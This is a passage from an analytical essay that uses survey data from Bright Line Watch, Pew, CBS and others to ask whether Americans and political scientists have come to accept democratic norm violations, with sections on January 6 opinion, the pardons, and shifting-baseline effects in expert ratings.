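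Restored stigma might not last, though, if it changed only what people say. *Norms of Democracy, Staged Democrats, and Supply of Exclusionary Ideology* (Valentim, 2024) uses the term "staged democrats" for people who profess liberal democratic values only to avoid disapproval. They are hard to tell apart from sincere democrats until something such as a secret vote reveals the difference.

To look for staged democrats, Valentim compared the official results of 329 Swiss referendums with what people told telephone interviewers about their votes. Positions that no far-right party supported got 1.7 percentage points more in the official count than in the surveys, while those that a far-right party supported got about 6.2 points more. Some of this difference may be due to far-right voters being less willing to take part in surveys, rather than to preference falsification. But politicians could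 still learn from the official count that these positions had more support than people admitted. This would explain why far-right parties became more exclusionary after such results, making fewer favorable references to minorities in their next manifestos.

Valentim studied the stigma against the far right, but he expects the same reasoning to apply to norms that lead people to profess support for democracy. It may apply less easily to a norm such as conceding a lost election. Swiss voters decide a single policy in a referendum, so the count reveals a hidden majority. Voters never vote separately on whether losers should concede, and people who disapprove of a candidate's refusal may vote for the candidate anyway. Their votes would then make the refusal look more popular than it is to anyone who infers voters' views from the result, as participants in Pittsburgh did when they took Trump's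 victory as evidence of their neighbors' views on immigration.

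## Surveys of what Americans accept from their leaders over time

Votes are a poor guide to what people approve of, so researchers also ask them directly. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, asked the public the same several questions in October 2019 and July 2026. Approval of norm-breaking tactics fell among both Republicans and Democrats between the two surveys, though it should have risen if years of frequent violations had loosened people's standards. But since early 2025 Republicans have become much more likely to believe that fraud pervades American elections, and people who believe that can excuse many violations without lowering their standards.

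### Approval of constitutional hardball

For *Democratic transgressions and constitutional hardball* (2019), Bright Line Watch asked 2,400 Americans how appropriate they considered various hardball tactics. Thirty-two percent considered it appropriate for a president to direct the Justice Department to investigate political opponents. A quarter accepted a Senate majority refusing to consider any Supreme Court nominee, and 38 percent accepted a party adding seats to the Court to change its partisan balance. Fifty-nine percent approved of statehood for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, and 54 percent approved of a pact among states to make the winner of the national popular vote president.

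Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 2,750 people. Republican approval had fallen by at least ten percentage points for each of four tactics: investigating opponents, refusing to consider nominees, adding seats to the Court, and statehood. Among Democrats, approval fell by 29 points for statehood and 17 points for the popular vote pact. Political scientists' views barely changed.

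The fall in Republican approval of investigating opponents is the strongest evidence here against normalization. In 2019 a majority of Trump's supporters accepted the tactic. By July 2026 Republicans had seen their own side use it, because his administration had prosecuted James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. If seeing the tactic used had made it look ordinary, their approval should have risen.

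Respondents may have adopted stricter standards, but they may also have had a different president in mind, because the question doesn't name one. A Republican who read it in 2019 probably thought of Trump, but in 2026 might have thought of Joe Biden, whose Justice Department charged Trump with federal crimes in 2023. The first survey also came two weeks after House Democrats opened an impeachment inquiry, when Trump's supporters may have been unusually willing to see him hit back.

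The Democrats' largest declines are even weaker evidence of their tolerance for violations. In 2019, 88 percent of political scientists considered statehood appropriate and 80 percent considered the popular vote pact appropriate, so a Democrat who stops supporting either one is hardly rejecting an attack on democracy. The pact also lost some of its partisan appeal in 2024, when Trump won the popular vote. Approval also falls when people switch from approving to "not sure", which was one of the options.

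### Redistricting between censuses

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew theirs early to gain five seats, and California Democrats answered with a plan to gain five of their own. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) reports that in a survey that September, 30 percent of respondents approved of one party redistricting outside the normal cycle. Ten months later, after many more states had redrawn their maps or seriously debated doing so, Bright Line Watch found that approval had dropped to 20 percent. It fell from 52 to 34 percent among Republicans and from 13 to 11 percent among Democrats, though the change among Democrats could be due to chance.

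Each survey used a new sample, so some of the decline in approval among Republicans could have come from people leaving the party, but this is unlikely to explain much of it. Of every 100 Republicans in 2025, 52 approved. For departures alone to lower the rate to 34 percent, about 27 of those 52 would have had to leave while all 48 who disapproved stayed. People who quit a party are more likely to be those who dislike what it is doing.

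The wording is a more serious problem, because the question mentions only "one party" without naming it. In 2025, Bright Line Watch showed randomly chosen respondents other versions that named the party moving first. Republican approval was 64 percent when Republicans moved first and 33 percent when Democrats did. It was 52 percent when the party was unnamed, which suggests that many Republicans had their own party in mind. By July 2026, Democrats were redrawing maps as well, so fewer Republicans may have assumed the question was about their own party. That could explain part of the decline, but it could explain all of it only if nearly every Republican had pictured Democrats moving first.

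Republicans may also have changed their minds about what redistricting achieves. Someone who approved of it because it would win five seats has less reason to approve once the other party has taken five back, even if they are no more attached to the norm than before.

A general question can also understate what people accept from their own leaders. In the 2025 survey, 69 percent of Republicans approved of the Texas plan, 17 points more than approved of an unnamed party doing the same thing.

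### A changed standard or a changed belief

People who believe that losers of fair elections should concede may still excuse a refusal if they come to think an election was fraudulent. In February 2025, three months after Trump's victory, half of Republicans told Bright Line Watch that the United States mostly or fully meets the standard of holding elections without pervasive fraud or manipulation. In July 2026, only 25 percent did, compared with 62 percent of Democrats. If 100 Republicans all thought that candidates should concede when they lose honest elections but not fraudulent ones, and their beliefs about fraud followed these figures, the number willing to excuse a refusal would rise from 50 to 75. A pollster who asked only about the refusal would report that the norm had collapsed, even though all 100 still held it.

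Bright Line Watch connects the decline to Trump's repeated, unsupported claims of fraud. These claims could plausibly have lowered trust, since his tweets did so among his supporters in the experiment by Clayton and colleagues. But Republican confidence in elections did not measurably change after Trump gave a national address during the survey, on July 16. Bright Line Watch also points to the growing likelihood that Democrats would win back Congress, because people tend to trust elections more when they expect their side to win.

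Figures from the Pew Research Center (2026) show how closely trust in elections follows a party's political fortunes. The table gives the share of each party's supporters who were very or somewhat confident that the coming election would be fair and accurate.

| | April 2020 (Trump president) | August 2022 (Biden president) | July 2024 (Biden president) | July 2026 (Trump president) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
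| Republicans | 75% | 46% | 47% | 55% |
| Democrats | 46% | 81% | 77% | 58% |

The November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, had a similar effect. In the States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, published in December, 1,222 people answered questions shortly before the vote and again shortly after. The share of Democrats who were confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56 to 73 percent. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence rose from 34 to 39 percent. The survey measured beliefs about elections, not views of how a loser should behave.

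Small differences in question wording produce very different estimates of these beliefs. In the July survey in which 25 percent of Republicans said elections were free of pervasive fraud, 58 percent were confident that votes nationwide would be counted as voters intended. Some may have thought that officials count ballots correctly but that ineligible people cast many of them. In October, YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* (2026) reported that most Republicans expected enough fraud to determine control of Congress. That month, Raderstorf and Kaplan (2026), in *NEW POLL*, concluded from a survey of 806 voters that Trump had not convinced even a plurality of Republicans that the election would be fraudulent.

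Raderstorf and Kaplan, who write for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, also found that Republicans strongly disapproved of disrupting elections or denying their results. This finding comes closer to measuring standards and suggests that many Republicans who suspect fraud still object to overriding a vote. A single poll can't show whether they objected more strongly ten years ago.

Bright Line Watch also measures standards by asking how important various principles are to democracy. *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that the public's answers were mostly stable across 35 principles. But fewer Republicans than before considered it important to protect free speech or to have constitutional and judicial limits on the president, and fewer Democrats considered it important to prevent political violence. Testing 35 principles in two parties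 involves 70 comparisons, so one or two of these changes could be due to chance. Even so, the drop in the share of Republicans who consider limits on the president important fits poorly with the idea that Republican standards have simply become stricter since 2019.

### How Democrats remember Trump's first term

Bright Line Watch regularly asks people to rate American democracy from 0 to 100, and in July 2026 it also asked them to rate past years. Democrats gave 2017 a 63, while Democrats surveyed that year had given it a 56. They also rated 2019 and 2020 higher than Democrats had at the time, by 5 and 8 points. Their baseline may have shifted, so that conduct that alarmed Democrats in 2017 now seems ordinary compared with that of Trump's second term.

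If so, their revised memory of Trump's first term makes the present look worse, which is unusual. A shifting baseline normally hides decline, because people forget how good things used to be. Democrats rated democracy at 50 in July 2026, which is 6 points below what they said in 2017 but 13 points below what they now remember. Their memory of 2024 does hide decline. They now rate that year at 52, but rated it at 62 at the time, so a 12-point decline under Trump's second presidency looks like 2 points in retrospect.

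The lower rating for 2024 also counts against the simplest version of the baseline explanation. If Democrats were rating earlier years more generously just because they had since seen worse, their ratings of all those years should have risen. Bright Line Watch suggests that they now associate 2024 with Trump's successful campaign. But Democrats surveyed soon after that election still rated democracy at 60, so his actions in office have probably also lowered their rating of 2024.

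Hindsight could explain the higher ratings for the first term. In 2017 Democrats did not know how far Trump would go or whether he would leave office if he lost. They now know that he left, and they could reasonably rate 2017 higher if some of what they feared did not happen. They would then have changed their view of how much danger democracy was in without changing what they consider acceptable.

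The Democratic Party's membership has also changed. Republicans rated democracy 12 points higher than Democrats in July 2018. If a fifth of today's Democrats were Republicans then and remember the period as Republicans saw it, they would raise the Democratic average by about 2.4 points. Even with this generous assumption about how many people switched, that is about a third of the 7-point difference for 2017. Researchers could rule this out by asking people who took part in the 2017 survey to rate that year again.

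Researchers could also test whether people use the scale differently by having them rate a fixed description. In the winter of 2025–26, Bright Line Watch asked the public to rate three imaginary countries. The one with competitive elections, independent courts and a free press got 79 points from Democrats and 68 from Republicans. If Democrats give the same description 85 in a few years, they will have become more generous in their ratings. Nobody asked the public this question in 2017, so it cannot be used to determine why ratings have changed since then.

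### Tolerance that depends on who is president

Republicans and Democrats both tolerate more from a president of their own party. *It's Not Just Trump* (Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, 2024) traced this back to 2006 using the AmericasBarometer, a survey that has asked Americans whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. Across seven surveys under four presidents, about 27 percent of people in the president's own party said yes, compared with about 11 percent in the opposing party. After accounting for who held the White House, Littvay and colleagues found no systematic difference between Republicans and Democrats.

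The president's supporters were most tolerant when the other party controlled at least part of Congress. Littvay and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of them could justify a shutdown under divided government, compared with 22 percent when one party controlled both branches. They think gridlock may frustrate the president's supporters. But tolerance may also grow over a presidency as people forget what living under the other party was like, and seven surveys are too few to separate the two explanations.

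Littvay and colleagues then ran surveys in August 2020, under Trump, and December 2021, under Biden. Both times, they asked about sixteen actions, ranging from enlarging the Supreme Court to banning protests and ignoring court rulings. Average support for these actions fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 points among Democrats. Results from Democrats alone could have been mistaken for evidence that Trump had normalized norm-breaking. If the parties were equal in size, overall support would have fallen by 1.5 points. The respondents came from an online marketplace and were not a random sample of Americans, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size.

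To find a lasting change, researchers have to compare periods when the same party held the presidency. The comparison between October 2019 and July 2026 is better evidence than most because Trump was president both times. However, Democrats controlled the House in 2019, while Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026. If Republicans react to hardball as the president's supporters did to the question about shutting down Congress, some of the fall in their approval reflects the end of divided government and might reverse in 2027, when Democrats take over Congress.

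One result from 2021 didn't follow the pattern. Republicans became even more willing to accept candidates who reject election results, and nearly half said they would accept one. Many of them thought the election they had just lost was stolen, so here again their answers could have changed because of what they believed had happened, even if their standards stayed the same. Rejecting election results is also the only action on the list that helps a losing party more than a winning one.

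### Retaliation

Support for some violations has grown even among people whose party lost power. In November 2021, when Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, 12 percent of them said their party should redraw districts to win seats even if it was technically illegal. In September 2025, when they held none of these, 27 percent said so. The share of Democrats who wanted to use federal regulators to restrict or shut down Fox News rose from 37 to 50 percent. Among Republicans, support for illegal redistricting rose from 10 to 16 percent, and support for using regulators this way against the liberal channel MSNBC rose from 38 to 47 percent.

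Trump's return to office could explain the Republican increases but not the Democratic ones, because the pattern that Littvay and colleagues found would predict a decline among Democrats. The Democratic increases are the clearest sign of looser standards in Bright Line Watch's surveys, though the circumstances probably contributed. Texas had just redrawn its congressional map, and Democrats in 2025 could back a crackdown on Fox News knowing that their party could not carry it out.

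The same survey asked whether one party may violate democratic norms after the other has done so to gain an advantage. Respondents could say this was always acceptable, sometimes acceptable to restore balance, or never acceptable. When their own party was retaliating, 73 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans said it was always or sometimes acceptable. When the other party was retaliating against theirs, 64 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans said it was never acceptable. A summary by Dartmouth, where two of the group's directors teach, calls this "a good deal of hypocrisy".

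Different people answered each version, so the survey can't show which respondents hold a double standard, but the results imply a minimum share who do. If 73 percent of Democrats accept retaliation by their own side and at most 36 percent accept it from Republicans, at least 37 percent of Democrats would answer the two versions differently. For Republicans, the minimum is 19 percent.

These answers suggest how violations could spread even while most people still disapprove of them. Only 13 percent of Democrats approved of an unnamed party redistricting first, but 61 percent approved of the other party responding in kind. Someone with this view thinks redistricting is wrong but supports it whenever the other side appears to have started it. Each party can usually point to an earlier offense by its rival, so both can escalate without either coming to see the practice as acceptable in itself.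 Bright Line Watch asked about retaliation when Democrats were out of power and Texas had just moved first, so the larger Democratic figure may reflect that moment more than any lasting difference between the parties.

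## American judgments of the January 6 attack since 2021

Pollsters have asked Americans about the January 6 attack year after year, whereas Bright Line Watch's questions concern unnamed presidents and parties. On January 6, 2021, supporters of Donald Trump forced their way into the US Capitol and delayed the certification of his election defeat. Republicans have since become less critical of the attack and of Trump's part in it, and by late 2025 most of them favored his pardons for the participants. But in December 2024 most Republicans still disapproved of the attack, and most opposed pardons for those who had committed violent crimes.

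### Republicans who removed the label

The attack initially drove some Republicans to cut their public ties to the party. Eady, Hjorth and Dinesen (2022), in *Do Violent Protests Affect Expressions of Party Identity?*, followed about 117,000 Americans whose Twitter biographies included partisan terms such as "Republican", "Democrat" or "MAGA". In the three weeks after the attack, 7 percent of the Republicans and 1 percent of the Democrats removed these terms, up from about 0.5 percent of each group in the three weeks before. Trump's election defeat had led only 2 percent of each group to remove them.

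Of the Republicans who removed the terms in the first week, only 6 percent had put any back by mid-March, when the study ended.

People may have removed the label because they felt less Republican, or only because it had become embarrassing, which would be preference falsification. Eady and colleagues reasoned that embarrassment should matter more to people who tweet under their real names. But users whose account names included a recognizable first name were no more likely to remove the label than other users, which suggests that at least part of the change was sincere. The test is crude because a first name alone rarely identifies anyone, and friends often know who is behind a pseudonym. The effect was smaller when the researchers counted only the words "Republican" and "Democrat", so some of these people were probably rejecting Trump more than the party.

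Surveys from the week of the attack differ on how far the reaction spread. *Do Violations of Democratic Norms Change Political Attitudes?* (2023) describes a survey of 900 employed Americans that was under way when the attack happened. Those who answered in the hours afterward were about 10 percentage points less likely to call themselves Republicans than those who answered earlier. The two groups were made up of different people, though, and upset Republicans may have been slower to respond that day. In *January 6 quasi-experiment reveals limited impact of anti-democratic actions*, Dolan (2024) reports only a limited effect on loyalty to the party.

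### Softer judgments on repeated questions

CBS News and the polling company YouGov have repeatedly asked Americans whether they approve of the people who forced their way into the Capitol. According to CBS News' *4 years later, Republicans' disapproval of Jan. 6 attack continues to soften*, the share of Republicans who strongly disapproved fell from 51 percent in January 2021 to 30 percent in December 2024. The decline began within months of the attack.

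Three other pollsters have repeated their questions: Pew Research Center, UMass Amherst (2023), and the University of Maryland together with The Washington Post. The table gives the main changes.

| Answer | Pollster | Group | First poll | Latest poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove of those who forced their way in | CBS News | Republicans | 51% (Jan. 2021) | 30% (Dec. 2024) |
| The event was an insurrection | UMass Amherst | All adults | 48% (Apr. 2021) | 41% (Jan. 2023) |
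| Trump bears no responsibility at all | Pew Research Center | Republicans | 46% (Jan. 2021) | 57% (Jan. 2022) |
| Trump bears a great deal of responsibility | University of Maryland | All adults | 43% (Dec. 2021) | 37% (Dec. 2023) |
| Legal punishments are fair or not harsh enough | University of Maryland | Republicans | 64% (Dec. 2021) | 55% (Dec. 2023) |

The CBS change is far too large to be due to chance. The Maryland polls were smaller, at just over 1,000 adults each. If about 300 in each were Republicans, the margin of error for a change between the polls would be about 8 points, so the 9-point fall in the last row barely exceeds it.

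Many Republicans never thought the participants were especially violent. In an Associated Press–NORC poll a year after the attack, only about four in ten Republicans remembered it as very or extremely violent (Amiri, 2022, *Despite brutal video, only GOP minority say 1/6 very violent*). Three in ten called it somewhat violent and another three in ten not violent (The Washington Times, 2022). That was a single poll, but the University of Maryland found that slightly fewer Republicans described the participants as "mostly violent" in 2023 than in 2021.

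In January 2021, most Republicans already did not hold Trump mainly responsible for the attack. The Blaze reports that NBC News found 11 percent of Republicans calling him solely or mainly responsible that month, and 9 percent in a later poll. Among Democrats, the share fell from 91 to 87 percent. The national share fell more, from 52 to 45 percent, so either independents' views changed more than those of Democrats or Republicans, or the parties' sizes changed.

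Whether polls show a decline in blame for Trump also depends on the question. *Declining share of Americans see Trump as primarily responsible for Jan. 6*, in The Hill, reports that the share assigning him a lot of blame in Pew's polls fell from 52 to 43 percent in a single year. But when UMass Amherst asked people to choose who was most responsible from a list, 45 percent chose Trump in April 2021 and 44 percent in January 2023. The share choosing the Capitol Police rose from 8 to 15 percent. Some people who no longer assigned Trump a lot of blame may still have thought he deserved more than anyone else.

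UMass Amherst also asked which words describe the participants. Between April 2021 and January 2023, the share of adults who chose "terrorists" fell from 43 to 34 percent, while the share who chose "rioters" barely changed, from 54 to 52 percent.

Support for prosecuting participants declined especially quickly among Republicans. The Washington Times (2022) reported a Pew finding that the share of Republicans who considered prosecution very important fell by nearly half between March and September 2021, to just over a quarter.

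### The pardons

Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack or shortened their sentences. Late that year, the nonprofit research group PRRI surveyed 5,735 adults. PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026) reports that 63 percent of Republicans, 22 percent of independents and 4 percent of Democrats favored the pardons. Overall, 29 percent of Americans favored them and 68 percent opposed them.

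YouGov's *Presidential Pardons* (2026) found similar support the following May, with 30 percent of adult citizens approving and 56 percent disapproving. Disapproval was lower, probably because respondents could answer "not sure", as 14 percent did. The questions differed too much to establish a trend, but the results don't suggest that the pardons became more popular.

Support for the pardons depends heavily on which participants a question mentions. Protect Democracy's *New poll finds Republicans oppose pardons for violent January 6 convicts* (2025), published in January 2025 shortly before Trump took office, reports a YouGov poll of people in competitive congressional districts. Among Republicans, 72 percent agreed with pardoning most participants, but 54 percent opposed pardons for people convicted of assaulting police officers, and 55 percent opposed them for people convicted of using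 a deadly or dangerous weapon. Since 72 and 54 add up to 126, at least 26 percent of these Republicans must have supported pardoning most participants but opposed pardons for assaults on police.

The pattern extends beyond competitive districts. States United's *Across Party Lines, Americans Oppose Pardons for Jan. 6 Violence* found that majorities of both parties opposed pardons for violent crimes in a national survey in December 2024. A few weeks after Trump issued the pardons, a Washington Post–Ipsos poll found that 83 percent of Americans opposed those for violent offenders and 55 percent opposed those for nonviolent offenders, according to Mediaite's *New WaPo Poll Reveals 83% of American Disapprove of Trump’s Jan. 6th*. PRRI's question did not mention violence or trespassing, so some of the Republicans who favored the pardons may have pictured people who had only walked through the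 building.

The change from strong to mild disapproval matters most for views on punishment. In December 2024, 70 percent of Republicans still disapproved of the people who had forced their way into the Capitol, but 40 percent disapproved only somewhat, according to CBS News (2024). Most Americans who disapproved somewhat wanted Trump to pardon those who had forced their way in. A pollster who counted only approval and disapproval would therefore have missed much of the decline in support for punishment.

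### Changed minds or changed membership

Republican opinion of the attack could have softened because people who condemned it left the party. In *Riot in the Party*, Loving and Smith study changes in voter registration after the attack and quote a Colorado man who felt "completely shocked and ashamed".

Departures from the party alone are very unlikely to explain why the share of Republicans who strongly disapproved of the attack fell from 51 to 30 percent in CBS polls. For every 100 Republicans in January 2021, 30 of the 51 who strongly disapproved would have had to leave while everyone else stayed. If 7 of the 51 had left, matching the 7 percent who removed Republican terms on Twitter, the share would have fallen only to 47 percent. If 20 people who did not strongly disapprove had then joined, it would still have been 39 percent. The first CBS poll also took place after the attack, so it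 already did not count people who had quit the party within hours as Republicans.

National figures provide a second test of whether opinions changed, because they aren't affected by people switching parties. The share of Americans who held Trump largely responsible fell by 9 points in Pew's surveys. That drop is too large to be due to chance in surveys of that size, so many people must have changed their answers, but the national figures don't show how many of them were Republicans.

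Data that followed the same people for several years could show whether they changed their minds or the parties' membership changed. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could compare individuals' answers over time, but its published figures compare the parties as a whole. Eady and colleagues followed individuals, but only for the first two months after the attack, when Republicans were moving away from the party.

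If Republicans did change their minds, they may have been following their leaders. Axios' *How Republicans have changed their tune on Jan. 6* (2024) describes how many of those leaders had softened their criticism by 2024. Republicans may also have become less angry with time. The polls can't separate these causes, but Democrats' views changed much less, which suggests that time alone doesn't explain the change.

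### Loyalty to Trump

Some Republicans may have given answers that supported Trump, whatever they thought of the attack. This is easier to check for factual claims than for moral judgments. The Sun Journal reports a Maryland poll in which a quarter of Americans said the false claim that the FBI instigated the attack was probably or definitely true. When asked what they based this on, 11 percent of the public said there was solid evidence and 13 percent said it was only their suspicion, so about half of those who endorsed the claim were not confident in it.

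Thirty-four percent of Republicans said the FBI had organized and encouraged the attack, as did 30 percent of independents. Loyalty to Trump can explain only part of that result, because independents had less reason to defend him.

Researchers sometimes pay people for correct answers to encourage them to say what they really believe. That doesn't work for questions about whether an attack was wrong, because there is no agreed answer to reward. The Protect Democracy poll provides an indirect test of sincerity. Trump had vowed to pardon people convicted over the attack, so Republicans who wanted only to support him would have approved of pardons for everyone. Most Republicans opposed pardons for violent offenders, which suggests that their answers reflected more than loyalty.

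Some Republicans may also have exaggerated their disapproval in January 2021, when politicians of both parties were condemning the attack. As the condemnation faded, they could have admitted to milder views without changing their minds. YouGov's online interviews reduce the pressure to hide such views but don't remove it. If many Republicans hid them at first, the fall from 51 to 30 percent overstates how much private disapproval declined.

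### New claims about what happened

Republicans may also have kept the same standards but come to believe a different account of the attack. A year afterward, four in ten Republicans said that the people who entered the Capitol were left-leaning groups pretending to be Trump supporters, according to CBS News' *A year after Jan. 6, violence still seen threatening U.S. democracy*. Someone who believed this could condemn the attack and still excuse Trump.

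However, many of these beliefs formed early. In December 2021, 30 percent of Republicans mainly blamed the Democratic Party, 24 percent the Capitol Police and 20 percent Antifa, a left-wing protest movement. According to UMass Amherst, these figures had changed little since April. CBS News likewise found that Americans described the event much as they had just after it happened. Yet during the same year Republicans became much less interested in having the participants prosecuted. New claims therefore do not explain the first part of the shift well, though they may have contributed more later, when the share of Americans who blamed the Capitol Police continued to rise.

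New evidence also did not increase the blame on Trump. Between the University of Maryland's 2021 and 2023 polls, congressional and criminal investigators revealed a great deal about his role. The pollsters concluded that many Americans had not changed their views in response. Some may never have heard the evidence or may not have trusted the investigators, so their unchanged views do not show that they were indifferent to facts.

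People who defended the participants often also described the participants' aims differently. In a CBS News poll a year after the attack, about a quarter of Americans called it "patriotism" or "defending freedom". When asked why, they mostly said the participants were exercising their right to protest and drawing attention to election fraud. Believing that the election was stolen may therefore have led people to excuse the attack, as it can lead them to excuse a refusal to concede.

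None of these polls can show how much false claims affected opinion, because people who already sympathized with the participants may have been quicker to believe the claims. Researchers could test this better by giving an accurate account of the violence to some Republicans, chosen at random, and comparing their judgments with those of other Republicans. If those who received the account disapproved of the attack much more, mistaken beliefs would account for much of the leniency.

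### Democrats' views and attitudes to violence

Democrats' judgments changed much less. In December 2024, 77 percent strongly disapproved of the people who had forced their way into the Capitol, and another 11 percent disapproved somewhat. In January 2023, 67 percent called the event an insurrection, compared with 14 percent of Republicans, according to Athol Daily News (2023). But Pew found that slightly fewer Democrats blamed Trump after a year, so part of the Republican change may have occurred because judgments ordinarily soften after any shocking event.

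In PRRI's survey, 35 percent of Republicans also opposed the pardons, including 12 percent who strongly opposed them. Few people in either party supported violence by their own side. Among all Americans, 6 percent said it was justified to push or punch a political opponent, and 5 percent said it was justified to kill one who posed a clear danger to the country.

PRRI has also asked since March 2021 whether "true American patriots" may have to resort to violence to save the country. Among Republicans, agreement rose from 28 percent that March to 35 percent in August, then dropped to 19 percent by late 2025. Among Democrats, it rose from 7 to 17 percent over the whole period. Replacing "true American patriots" with "everyday Americans" barely changed the results, so the flattering phrase doesn't explain them.

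Republicans thus became more lenient toward the January 6 participants without becoming more supportive of political violence in general. But the question is about whether the country needs saving, and people are less likely to think it does when their own party holds the presidency. Republican agreement fell significantly after Trump won in 2024, so it could rise again under a Democratic president.

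## Whether experts' standards have shifted

Polls measure what the public accepts, but claims that American democracy has declined often rest on ratings by political scientists. These experts could also get used to norm violations. If they then judged each new violation by a looser standard, their ratings would understate the decline. Some critics suspect instead that years of alarm about democracy have made experts stricter and their ratings too gloomy.

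### Shifting baselines

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly introduced the idea of a shifting baseline in a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*. He argued that fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. The stocks are smaller when the next generation starts work, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as normal. If stocks fall from 100 to 70 during one generation's careers and from 70 to 49 during the next, each generation sees a loss of 30 percent, but the total loss is 51 percent.

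Pauly offered an argument and some illustrations but no measurement. He wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously because they preserve earlier baselines. One anecdote came from a colleague's grandfather, who complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

A person's baseline can also shift within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies* (2019), Moore and colleagues used more than two billion American tweets to study when people comment on the weather. People tweeted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but the effect faded if recent years had been similar. The pattern suggested that people judge what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. Yet the unusual temperatures still made the tone of people's tweets more negative after they had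 stopped remarking on them.

If political scientists judged presidents the same way, an expert in October 2020 would have compared Trump mainly with Barack Obama's second term. An expert in July 2026 would have compared him with the years from mid-2018 to mid-2024, which include more than half of his own first term and the January 6 attack. The same conduct would have seemed less abnormal in 2026. But political scientists study history and may depend less on recent memory, so we can't assume the weather estimate applies to them.

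### When instances of a category become rarer or more common

What people count as a violation also depends on how many they see. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed participants hundreds of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rarer, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to stay consistent. Participants also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject harmless research proposals when unethical ones did.

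The reverse case matters more for normalization because violations by a norm-breaking leader become more common. Levari and colleagues tested this case in one experiment, in which participants called fewer borderline dots blue when blue dots became more common. The researchers did not run this version with faces or research proposals, so they did not show the reverse effect for moral judgments.

If the reverse effect extends to politics, experts would stop counting milder violations as threats to democracy once serious ones became frequent, but they would probably still condemn the serious ones. In the winter of 2025–26, Bright Line Watch found that 96 percent of experts considered it a threat to democracy that Trump had told his attorney general to prosecute his political enemies. This shows that experts still recognize a flagrant violation, but it is little evidence about borderline cases,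 where Levari and colleagues found the change.

### A rating of 61 in 2020 and 60 in 2026

Political scientists at American universities have also rated US democracy on Bright Line Watch's 0–100 scale since 2017. The table shows their average ratings in selected surveys.

| Survey | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| October 2020 (lowest of Trump's first term) | 61 |
| November 2021 (lowest under Biden) | 66 |
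| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

The July 2026 average came from 568 political scientists, and Bright Line Watch describes it as statistically equivalent to the October 2020 average of 61. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 17 points, two surveys of this size can't reliably distinguish averages less than 2 points apart. That calculation accounts only for chance variation, so it can't show whether experts used the scale differently in 2026.

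Experts' standards may have shifted. In July 2026, 41 percent of the experts said the United States had unfairly tilted elections and only weak checks on those in power. Another 55 percent thought elections were free and fair but the checks only moderate, and 3 percent thought the checks were strong. This is a bleak description of a country whose score is about the same as in 2020. But without answers to the same question from 2020, nobody can tell whether experts would have described the country more favorably then.

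The group of experts who responded also changed between 2020 and 2026. Pauly's account concerns generations, and some of the political scientists in the 2026 survey began their careers after Trump first took office. If a fifth of the respondents had no professional memory of an earlier period and rated the country 10 points higher than their colleagues for that reason, the average would rise by 2 points. Bright Line Watch can't compare age groups because it protects experts' anonymity by not collecting demographic information from them. But it gives each expert an identification number that stays the same across surveys, so it could check whether those who took part in both 2020 and 2026 gave similar ratings each time. That would remove the effect of turnover, but not of changes in the experts' own standards.

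### Ratings of other countries and of imaginary ones

One way to detect a change in experts' standards is to see how they rate something that has not changed. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts gave Canada 84 in October 2022, the highest rating of any country in that survey. By 2025 Canada's rating had risen to 88. If Canadian democracy stayed the same and experts rated every country 4 points higher than before, a 60 for the United States in 2025 would equal about 56 by 2022 standards.

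That is a weak basis for correcting the American ratings. Experts may have rated Canada higher because it looked better beside the United States, whose rating had just fallen sharply. They may also have become more generous at the top of the scale but not in the middle, and the comparison leaves out the two years after October 2020. The country ratings are more useful for interpreting the current score. In July 2026 experts rated the United States at 60, the same score they had given Mexico the year before, slightly below Poland at 63 and far below Britain at 83.

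The three imaginary countries that the public rated are better benchmarks because their descriptions stay fixed. They are a strong democracy, an illiberal democracy and a non-democracy. In the illiberal democracy, for example, opposition campaigns have less access to venues and the media, prosecutors answer to the executive, and courts seldom overturn the executive's actions. Experts first rated the descriptions in September 2025. When they rated them again that winter, they gave the illiberal democracy 47 and the strong democracy 93.

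These two ratings allow a simple correction. If *U* is the rating of the United States, *I* that of the illiberal democracy and *S* that of the strong one, the United States' position between the other two is (*U* − *I*)/(*S* − *I*). For July 2026 this is (60 − 47)/(93 − 47), or 28 percent of the way from illiberal to strong. Suppose that in 2028 experts rate the United States at 66, but also raise the illiberal democracy to 55 and leave the strong one at 93. The American position would then be 11/38, or 29 percent, so nearly all of the apparent improvement would have come from more generous ratings.

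Bright Line Watch first used these descriptions in 2025, so they can't show whether experts' standards loosened between 2020 and 2025. The 28 percent figure also combines a July rating of the United States with ratings of the imaginary countries from the previous winter.

### Experts' principles and their forecasts

Experts' views of constitutional hardball, which were measured before October 2020, have barely changed since 2019. In 2026 they still supported statehood for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico and considered it inappropriate to use the Justice Department against opponents or to refuse to consider Supreme Court nominees. Their views on the importance of the 35 democratic principles also did not change significantly in the winter surveys.

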